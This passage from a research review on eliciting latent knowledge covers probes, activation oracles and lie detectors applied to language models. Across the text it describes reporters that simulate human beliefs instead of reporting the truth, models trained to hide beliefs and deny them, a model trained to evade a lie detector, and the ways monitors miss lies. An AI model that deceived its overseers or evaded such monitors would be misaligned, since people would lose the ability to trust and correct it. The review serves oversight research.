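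where P stands for the model's own probabilities. Suppose an evaluator's feedback is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation. If the training method has no preference among models that perform equally well in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every fully capable model will simulate the evaluator.

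The first result shows that a dishonest model is possible, not that it is likely. Real training methods do have preferences, for example for simpler solutions, and many proposals try to use such a preference to favour the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for proposals in early 2022 and received 197. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* sorts most of them into families and gives a counterexample to each. Christiano and colleagues had already done the same for their own ideas. The table gives four examples from the two documents:

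| Proposal | Why it might favour the translator | How a bad reporter could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise complexity | The translator only looks up facts, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor is large enough, looking up a fact may take a longer program than simulating a person |
| Reward answers that vary even when the video doesn't | The simulator's answers depend only on the video | The reporter can vary its answers at random |
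| Penalise abrupt changes in the answer | The simulator's answer flips as soon as a trick becomes too fast for the camera to catch | A tiny change in the activations, such as one that stands for "not", can mean a big change in the world |
| Have one person play tricks that another can't detect, and use the first person's labels | A simulator of the second person gets these cases wrong | The reporter can simulate a more careful person and still miss tricks that nobody understands |

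Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal if they can describe any plausible predictor for which it fails, even an unlikely one, because they want a method that will keep working however capable models become. Their counterexamples therefore don't show that the rejected proposals would fail on the networks people train.

### What if the predictor doesn't know?

One assumption listed in the forum post *Core assumptions of ELK* is that the predictor "knows" whether the diamond is in the vault. Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge, but they describe several signs of it. One is a feature of the predictor's computation that lowers the loss because it tracks the fact. Researchers look for much the same thing when they edit a representation and check whether the output changes.

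When a network represents a fact and uses it, its later layers already extract the fact from the activations. A short translation may therefore exist, and a reporter might be able to extract the fact from the same activations.

If a model represents a fact internally but doesn't use that representation, its answers would suggest that it doesn't know the fact, even though someone examining its internal states could find it.

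If the network never computed a fact, reading its activations will not reveal it. The question has to trigger the computation, so the model must receive the question and be able to work out the answer.

This can happen in the vault too. Suppose a thief first rigs the camera to keep showing a recording of the diamond, and only then decides whether to take it. The video is the same either way. A perfect predictor has to represent the rigged camera, but it doesn't need to infer whether the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues use a similar thief to show that a predictor may infer what people will believe before it infers what is true. A predictor trained only on video might never make the second inference.

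The blog post *Is ELK enough?* describes plans that contain all the information needed to locate the diamond. It says that with some reasonable predictors, even a direct translator would say "Yes" for these plans wherever the diamond is. In the rigged camera case, people could still protect themselves by rejecting any plan that tampers with the camera, but only if they thought to ask about it.

Formal treatments tend to set aside the possibility that a question is about something the model doesn't represent. Friedl and colleagues assume that the model's picture of the world contains the same variables as the world. *Implications of automated ontology identification* discusses methods that have to work only when the predictor's intermediate results are close enough to what the question requires.

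### Asking an Othello network who is ahead

Othello is simple enough to illustrate these possibilities. Suppose researchers attach a reporter to a network trained to predict moves, and ask the reporter which player has more discs. The labels come from a person who follows the list of moves but always forgets to flip discs captured diagonally. To keep the labels correct, the researchers use only games without diagonal captures, most of which are very short.

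After Black opens with E3, White can reply with D3 or F3. Only the first reply could appear in the training data:

| White's reply | Disc captured | True count | The person's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | D4, along a column | 3 to 3 | 3 to 3 |
| F3 | E4, along a diagonal | 3 to 3 | 4 to 2 for Black |

After F3, a direct translator would say that the players are level, and a simulator of the person would say that Black is ahead.

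The translator could be very simple here. Linear probes can tell whether each tile is "mine", "yours" or empty. If a probe gives tile t a value v(t) of about 1 for mine, −1 for yours and 0 for empty, then

lead of the player to move ≈ v(A1) + v(A2) + … + v(H8)

Each v(t) is a weighted sum of the activations, so their total is also a weighted sum. The translator could compute the lead with a single list of 512 weights, plus a check of whose turn it is. The simulator would have to replay the game with the person's faulty rules, which looks like much more work. A penalty on complexity should therefore favour the translator.

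The same formula makes it harder to tell what the network represents. A linear probe could find the lead by adding up the discs itself, even if the network never did.

A network trained on games whose players take more risks when behind may compute the lead and use it to predict moves. If so, editing the lead inside the network should make it predict bolder or more cautious moves.

In random games, the lead doesn't affect the next move, so an edit that changed only the lead should leave the network's predictions unchanged. A reporter could still answer questions about the lead by adding up the tiles.

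The network might also fail to represent the colours of some discs, especially late in a game. If so, no reader can recover the count from the activations. A reporter that also sees the list of moves could replay the game, but it would then be working out the board itself instead of reading it from the network. Its training labels also wouldn't determine whether it should turn the discs on diagonals, because that never came up in its training games.

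Two tests would help to tell these possibilities apart:

| State of the lead | A probe trained on true counts from all kinds of position | An edit that changes the lead but not the legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Represented and used | Accurate | Changes the predicted moves |
| Recoverable but inert | Accurate | Has no effect |
| Not recoverable | No better than on simple statistics of the moves | There is nothing to edit |

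Neither test shows which reporter the training produced. One could find out by testing it on positions with diagonal captures, where a program can supply the true count. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello networks to say who had more discs, pretraining helped, but they didn't restrict the labels to simple positions, so their result doesn't show which of the two reporters that restriction would produce.

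Nobody has a program that supplies the truth about the vault, but another test doesn't need one. After the moves E3 and F3, researchers could edit the network's activations so that they represent E4 as black again, without changing the list of moves. A direct translator should change its answer from "level" to "Black". A reporter that simulates the person from the list of moves should say "Black" both before and after the edit. The test requires researchers to know how the network represents a disc.

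Training the reporter to pass such tests would also be risky. The Alignment Research Center describes a reporter that simulates a human unless it detects an edit, in which case it gives the answer the edit calls for.

### Different concepts

The Othello network's "mine" and "yours" differ only slightly from a person's black and white, but that was enough to make the first linear probes perform poorly. A more capable model's categories might be much further from ours. Christiano and colleagues call this ontology mismatch. For example, a predictor might represent the vault as a huge number of atoms and have no single feature that stands for the diamond.

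In that case the model has the fact and uses it, but the translation may be long. Christiano and colleagues show why this matters with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. Their imagined predictor tracks every cell, while the people see only how many cells are on in each 1,000 by 1,000 block and think in terms of objects that move across the grid.

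A reporter that translates has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, while one that simulates people needs only their rules for how objects behave. As the objects grow to include more cells, the stored patterns grow in proportion and the rules grow more slowly. Eventually the human simulator becomes simpler than the translator, and a penalty on complexity then favours the wrong reporter.

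Networks and people might still end up with much the same concepts, because both deal with the same world. The board positions, maps and calendars that researchers have found in networks give this some support. But researchers looked for those concepts because people already had them, so the findings are weak evidence about how much of a network's computation uses other concepts. Christiano and colleagues think that language models may mostly use human concepts, but that some of their computation may work in quite alien ways.

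*Prizes for ELK proposals* assumes only that some mapping exists between the predictor's model and the human one, because both reflect the same reality. The mapping may not be short, and training may not find it.

The Othello example suggests a further limit. Two systems that model the same world may form different concepts if their tasks require different information about it. Who is ahead is a very natural concept, and one of the first things a person would ask about a game, but a network that predicts random moves has no use for it.

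### Asking a model that can already talk

A model trained on human text has two advantages over the Othello network. It already has words for diamonds and cameras, and it can take a question as input and start working on it. The second advantage matters most for facts the model hasn't yet computed, such as the contents of a box it hasn't been asked about. Feng and Steinhardt's edits also showed that a model's answers can depend on what it represents.

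However, training on text also teaches a model to predict what people say. Christiano and colleagues point out that the predictor needs a good model of human behaviour anyway, and that a reporter could reuse it to simulate people. The training that gives a model the words for an honest answer therefore also makes a dishonest one easier to produce. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a hypothetical language model that answers every question, including whether it is being honest, by calculating what the questioner is most likely to believe. *Article review discovering latent knowledge Burns Ye et al* gives the extreme example of a model that says, in Danish, that it doesn't speak Danish, because a denial is the more probable continuation.

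*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use what a language model knows about evaluators. During training, the model receives labels describing the quality of the oversight, which ranges over several levels. In use, it is asked to act as though the evaluator were ideal. The Alignment Research Center had considered similar proposals and noted that no training example comes from an ideal evaluator, so a model that has learned how the real labels were produced may behave badly when given a label that could never have occurred.

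A model's internal activations can also provide evidence of what it knows. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* that probes trained on easy questions that a model answered truthfully often tracked the truth on harder questions that the model answered falsely.

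## Experiments in reading model beliefs for oversight

To test whether a probe can recover what a model knows when its answers are false, researchers need a model that gives wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly. Mallen and colleagues made such models by fine-tuning eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. Every prompt includes a name, and the models learn to answer correctly when the name is Alice and to follow a rule that is often wrong when it is Bob.

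### Alice's questions and Bob's

Three of the 12 datasets show how this works:

| Question | Bob's rule | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | "True" if the result is the correct sum with its first digit increased by one | Larger numbers |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | "Yes" if the city is in the Eastern Hemisphere | Smaller cities |
| Is this review positive? | "Positive" if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words | Reviews that other models find hard to judge |

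In the main test, the researchers trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. An overseer would be in a similar position if people could check only honest answers to easy questions. As with the reporter in the vault, the training examples don't determine whether the probe should track the truth or the model's answer.

They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. They then calculated

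gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

On hard questions, a probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 at predicting the correct ones, which sets the floor. The ceiling is 0.87, the score of a probe trained on correct labels and tested on Alice's questions. The best method scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. It recovered 89% of the gap when the researchers trained on Alice's questions and tested on Bob's without separating easy from hard.

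The choice of layer mattered a lot. Probes in the middle layers usually still tracked the truth on Bob's questions, while some in later layers tracked Bob's answers instead. Both did well on Alice's questions, so an overseer couldn't have told them apart from those questions alone. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well on the kind of question it was trained on as a probe at any other layer.

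It isn't surprising that the model represents the correct sum, since Bob's rule for sums requires it and the model has to process the equation before it reaches the name that determines whose answer to give. The hemisphere and review questions are more interesting because the name comes first and Bob's rule uses neither latitude nor the review's actual sentiment, yet the best method still recovered 92% of the gap on each. If the model was following Bob's rule, its representation of the correct answer probably had no effect on its output, though confirming this would require editing that representation.

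However, these models may be unusually easy to read. Their fine-tuning rewarded correct answers to half of the questions, which favored continuing to compute the truth. Even among randomly weighted probes that worked on Alice's easy questions, slightly more than half leaned towards the truth on Bob's hard ones. Results also varied by subject, and the best method recovered only 40% of the gap on science questions.

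Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's questions without any examples of them. They recorded the typical pattern of probe outputs across layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far new cases differed from it. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. An overseer could use this method to decide when to distrust the model's answer, though it doesn't provide the correct one.

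### Turning activations into statements

A yes-or-no probe needs someone to supply the statement it judges. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, instead tried to list what a model had taken from a text. Suppose the text reads "Nora lives in Chile. Omar lives in Kenya." Their method, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, has three steps:

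1. Word probes look for names, countries, occupations and foods at each token. Each possible word has its own direction in the activations, and the probe picks the best match or reports that there is none.
2. A binding similarity score measures how strongly the model connects each country with each name.
3. The method pairs each country with the name that scores highest, which gives "Nora lives in Chile" and "Omar lives in Kenya".

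The second step builds on the binding vectors that Feng and Steinhardt found earlier. The researchers first erased the difference between the two pairs' binding vectors, so the model could only guess who lived where. They then nudged a name's activations in direction x and a country's in direction y, and measured the probability F(x, y) of the correct answer. If F rises only when the two nudges match, the model uses those directions for binding. The matrix of second derivatives, H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF, summarises this for all pairs of directions. The 50 most important of its 5,120 dimensions were enough for the binding score.

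They tested the method on a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2. Each text contained six facts about two people. The probes trained only on simple template sentences, but the tests also included short stories and Spanish translations of those stories. The table gives the number of statements shared by the decoded list and the true list, divided by the number that appear in either:

| Text | Decoded statements | Model's answers |
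|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, with a misleading instruction | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Stories, with a misleading instruction | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Spanish, with a misleading instruction | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Spanish, after training to answer wrongly | 0.68 | 0.00 |

The decoded lists were often incomplete or partly wrong. All six statements were right for 55% of the stories and 26% of the Spanish texts. But the pairing step clearly worked. When the researchers replaced the binding dimensions with random ones, the score on templates fell to 0.33. A method that found every word but paired half of them wrongly would get the same score, because the decoded and correct lists would share three of the nine different statements they contained between them.

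The last four rows cover two settings in which the decoded statements matched the text more closely than the model's answers did. The third setting involved gender stereotypes about occupations. The model's answers leaned towards the stereotype even when the text contradicted it. The decoded bindings also leaned that way, though much less, so some of the bias was already present in the model's representation of the text.

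Every fact the probes decoded was stated in the prompt, so an overseer could have read the text instead, or asked another model to read it. Because the probes decode what the text says, even a perfect decoder would return false statements if the text were false. A model must have the right answer to avoid it reliably, so the first two settings probably left the facts intact. The experiment supports using such probes to notice when a model is misreporting its input, but it doesn't show whether they could find a conclusion that the prompt doesn't state.

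### Truth and things that resemble it

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argued in 2023 that truth probes may find something other than truth. They trained probes on LLaMA 30B's activations for true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. The probes generally did well on subjects left out of their training. But five of the six probes they tested did worse than chance on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

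They also objected, more generally, that people can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and that those statements tend to be widely believed and to appear in textbooks. A probe that detects whether a statement is widely believed would do as well on them as one that detects whether it is true, just as the human simulator does as well as the direct translator in training.

Contrast-consistent search, a method that Collin Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022, avoids labels altogether. It takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻ and looks for a probe whose outputs p minimise

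(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one, and the second discourages values near one half. Levinstein and Herrmann got accuracies of only 50% to 57% with this method. They also pointed out that truth isn't the only property that meets the consistency condition. For example, the probability that a statement is both true and widely believed also adds up to one with the probability that it is false or not widely believed.

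Training without labels also didn't help much in the experiments with Alice and Bob. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, which is how its designers meant people to use it.

Levinstein and Herrmann reject some critics' claim that a system that only predicts tokens can't have beliefs. An investor may care only about profit, but still needs accurate beliefs about companies to make one. Tracking the truth similarly helps a language model predict text in many contexts, but not all, just as tracking who is ahead doesn't help a network predict moves in random Othello games. Since a language model also has to predict what people wrongly believe, a probe has to distinguish the truth from popular opinion.

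### Where truth probes work

Later tests suggest that the trouble with negation depends partly on which layer is probed. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were almost perfect on similar statements but got negated ones almost exactly backwards. Probes in the middle layers handled both kinds of statement. The choice of layer may not fully explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers of a different model.

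Statements that require some working out were harder for probes to classify. Each statement in one set was about five cities, for instance that exactly two of them were in Germany. Probes trained on this set reached an AUROC of 0.82, but probes trained on the same kind of statement about two cities scored only 0.57 on it. Probes trained on one-step arithmetic did much worse on two- and three-step arithmetic. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers, and their largest model had 9 billion parameters. Some models may not have worked out whether the statements were true.

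The truth direction that probes found also depended on whether the prompt asked the model to judge the statement. For simple facts, the directions with and without that request were almost perpendicular, so a monitoring probe trained on one kind of prompt may not work on another. Capability may matter too, since *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in more capable models.

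Probes that transfer well between subjects can still miss an important kind of falsehood. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these generally worked on the other four. The same probes scored about 0.55, close to chance, when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. Some of these cases may not have been lies, because a model might reasonably trust an expert.

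A probe trained on all the kinds of falsehood together did well on every one, so the model does have a general truth direction, which a probe trained on only one kind doesn't find. But when the researchers edited a smaller Llama model along such a direction, its preference for correct answers fell, while editing along subject-specific directions usually raised it. The general direction may therefore help a monitor even if the model doesn't use it to choose its answers, though both effects were small.

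### Testing on models that lie

A model trained to say false things may have come to believe them, or may just have learned a stock reply, so a detector that finds no lie in it could be right. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) looked at seven families of publicly available models built to keep secrets and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

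The researchers, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore trained 13 new models that mention the hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One model has learned that the user is a woman. It uses feminine endings when it translates the user's sentences into French, but when asked directly, it answers that it has no information about the user's gender. The model can thus apply the belief to tasks that don't mention it.

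The table compares lies that a prompt told models to tell with lies these new models told. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so 0.5 is chance:

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on facts under honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
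| Classifier using replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. That score overstates the detector's performance, because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Across 31 models with up to a trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on prompted lies when the models were more capable. Nobody has shown that this also holds for trained lies.

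Such tests are partly circular because researchers must already have some way to read a model's belief to show that it believes the opposite of what it says. The tests therefore leave out the best-hidden lies. Methods that use no labels, or only easy ones, have similar problems. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets around three realistic difficulties and found no method that reliably did well on all of them.

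### Asking one model about another's activations

A probe answers one question or fills in one kind of statement, but a language model could take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in words. Alexander Pan and colleagues named this task LatentQA in 2024. In the vault scenario, such a model is a reporter.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained reporters of this kind for general use. An oracle starts as a copy of the target model. The researchers run a text through the target, record its activations at a middle layer, and give the oracle a prompt containing one placeholder token per recorded activation, followed by a question. Early in the oracle's computation, they add the target's activations v to those at the placeholder, h:

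h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling gives v the same length as h. Training then adjusts a small set of added weights so that the oracle answers correctly. The training data had about a million examples across three tasks: answering questions about the target's instructions, classifying texts, and predicting the words before or after the recorded activations. The prediction task needs no human labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like.

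The researchers then tested the oracles on fine-tuned models with secrets, a kind of model absent from the oracles' training. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on a model's internals. Other models followed instructions hidden in encoded text, and the oracle was right about these 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best such method.

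A further test used models trained on biographies of 100 invented people. The prompt gave only a person's name, and the oracle had to answer questions such as what food that person liked. Oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The target models could answer more than 80% of such questions themselves, but they did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, so the facts may have been hard to extract by any method.

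Oracles also weren't trained to express uncertainty, so they often give a definite answer when they have little evidence for it.

### Whose knowledge is it?

A reporter that is itself a language model can also be right by reconstructing the target's input from the activations and answering from that text, or by answering from what it learned in its own training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) showed that both can explain apparent successes.

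They first tested questions from earlier studies, such as naming a country's currency from activations for the country. A Llama reporter trained by the LatentQA method was right 64% of the time, and so was the same Llama model when given only the text and no activations. They then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. Answering from the reconstruction worked about as well as the reporter on most question types.

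Next they trained a target on invented people with invented attributes, which the reporter had not been trained on. The reporter got none of the attributes right. They also reversed the arrangement, training the reporter on these people but not the target. The reporter should then have found no answers in the target, but it still answered correctly 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, so those answers must have come from the reporter itself.

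These experiments suggest a set of controls. The last one below comes from the work on editing representations:

| Control | Result if the reporter reads the target's knowledge |
|---|---|
| Give the reporter the input text without the activations | It does worse |
| Ask about facts that only the target has learned | It answers correctly |
| Ask about facts that only the reporter has learned | It can't answer |
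| Edit a fact in the target's activations and keep the text the same | Its answer changes to match |

The oracles' success with secret words passes the second control, because the words were in neither the prompt nor the oracles' training examples. The success is modest, though, because most of the answers were wrong.

Oracles have been harder to use outside such games. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles' answers were often too vague to check, that they gave made-up details when asked for specifics, and that many apparent successes came from paraphrasing nearby text. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) mentions tests in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

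*Building Better Activation Oracles* reported modest improvements from training on text that the target model had written and from choosing questions that an oracle can't answer from reconstructed text. In November 2026, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* described a newer oracle that receives activations from every layer of a 27-billion-parameter target instead of one. Over a third of the oracle's training examples concern what the target has inferred about the user.

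The AI company Anthropic (2026) took a different approach with natural language autoencoders. One model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes training the two models together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. This training needs no labelled answers, but it also doesn't require the descriptions to be true. The models could learn to use words as a code, so that a false description still allows an accurate rebuild. The blog post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* raises this objection and notes that Anthropic itself found most of the claims in the descriptions implausible.

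### What a monitor can infer

A decoded belief that contradicts a model's answer is a good reason to investigate, but it is weaker evidence of a lie when lies are rare. Cooney and colleagues corrected the published results for one probe and found that it caught 73% of lies at a setting meant to flag 1% of honest answers. At those rates, if a model gave 100,000 answers and 100 were lies, the probe would catch 73 lies and flag 999 honest answers. Only about 7% of the answers it flagged would be lies.

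A monitor can improve on this by combining methods that make different mistakes. Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than other sources of information, as long as its errors don't coincide with theirs. Cooney and colleagues say that detectors might contribute to an investigation alongside other tools, but that current ones can't support a claim such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model doesn't believe it has a certain goal".

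Even a correct reading of a model's belief may not predict what the model will do, as Bob's hemisphere questions suggest. To infer that a belief guides the model's behaviour, a monitor needs to edit the belief and check whether the behaviour changes, or find the model using it in another task, as with the French translations.

Failing to find a belief is even weaker evidence. The model may not compute a fact until someone asks about it, as with the contents of a box, or the probe may be reading the wrong layer. The reporter can also fail. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept being present in the activations and an oracle being able to put it into words. The accompanying post of the same name describes oracles that couldn't name the concept involved in their fine-tuning. An ordinary oracle could still recover the concept, and a linear probe could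 find it inside the failing oracle. The failing oracle was usually confident in its wrong answer.

An oracle's effectiveness also depends on the model it is built from. Karvonen and colleagues built each oracle from a version of the target that had no secret yet. *Activation oracles significantly underperform* reports that oracles built from models that already had the hidden behaviour were much less effective. A developer who doesn't know when a problem arose may have no clean version to start from.

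A model can also be deliberately trained to defeat a detector. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) includes a model trained to evade its proposed method and recommends using that method together with other checks.

A monitor should therefore test the same probe or oracle on beliefs the same model is known to hold before treating a negative result as evidence that a belief is absent. These known beliefs should resemble the suspected one in how the model acquired it and how much inference it requires, because a probe that can detect the model's knowledge of France's capital may still miss a goal the model learned to deny.
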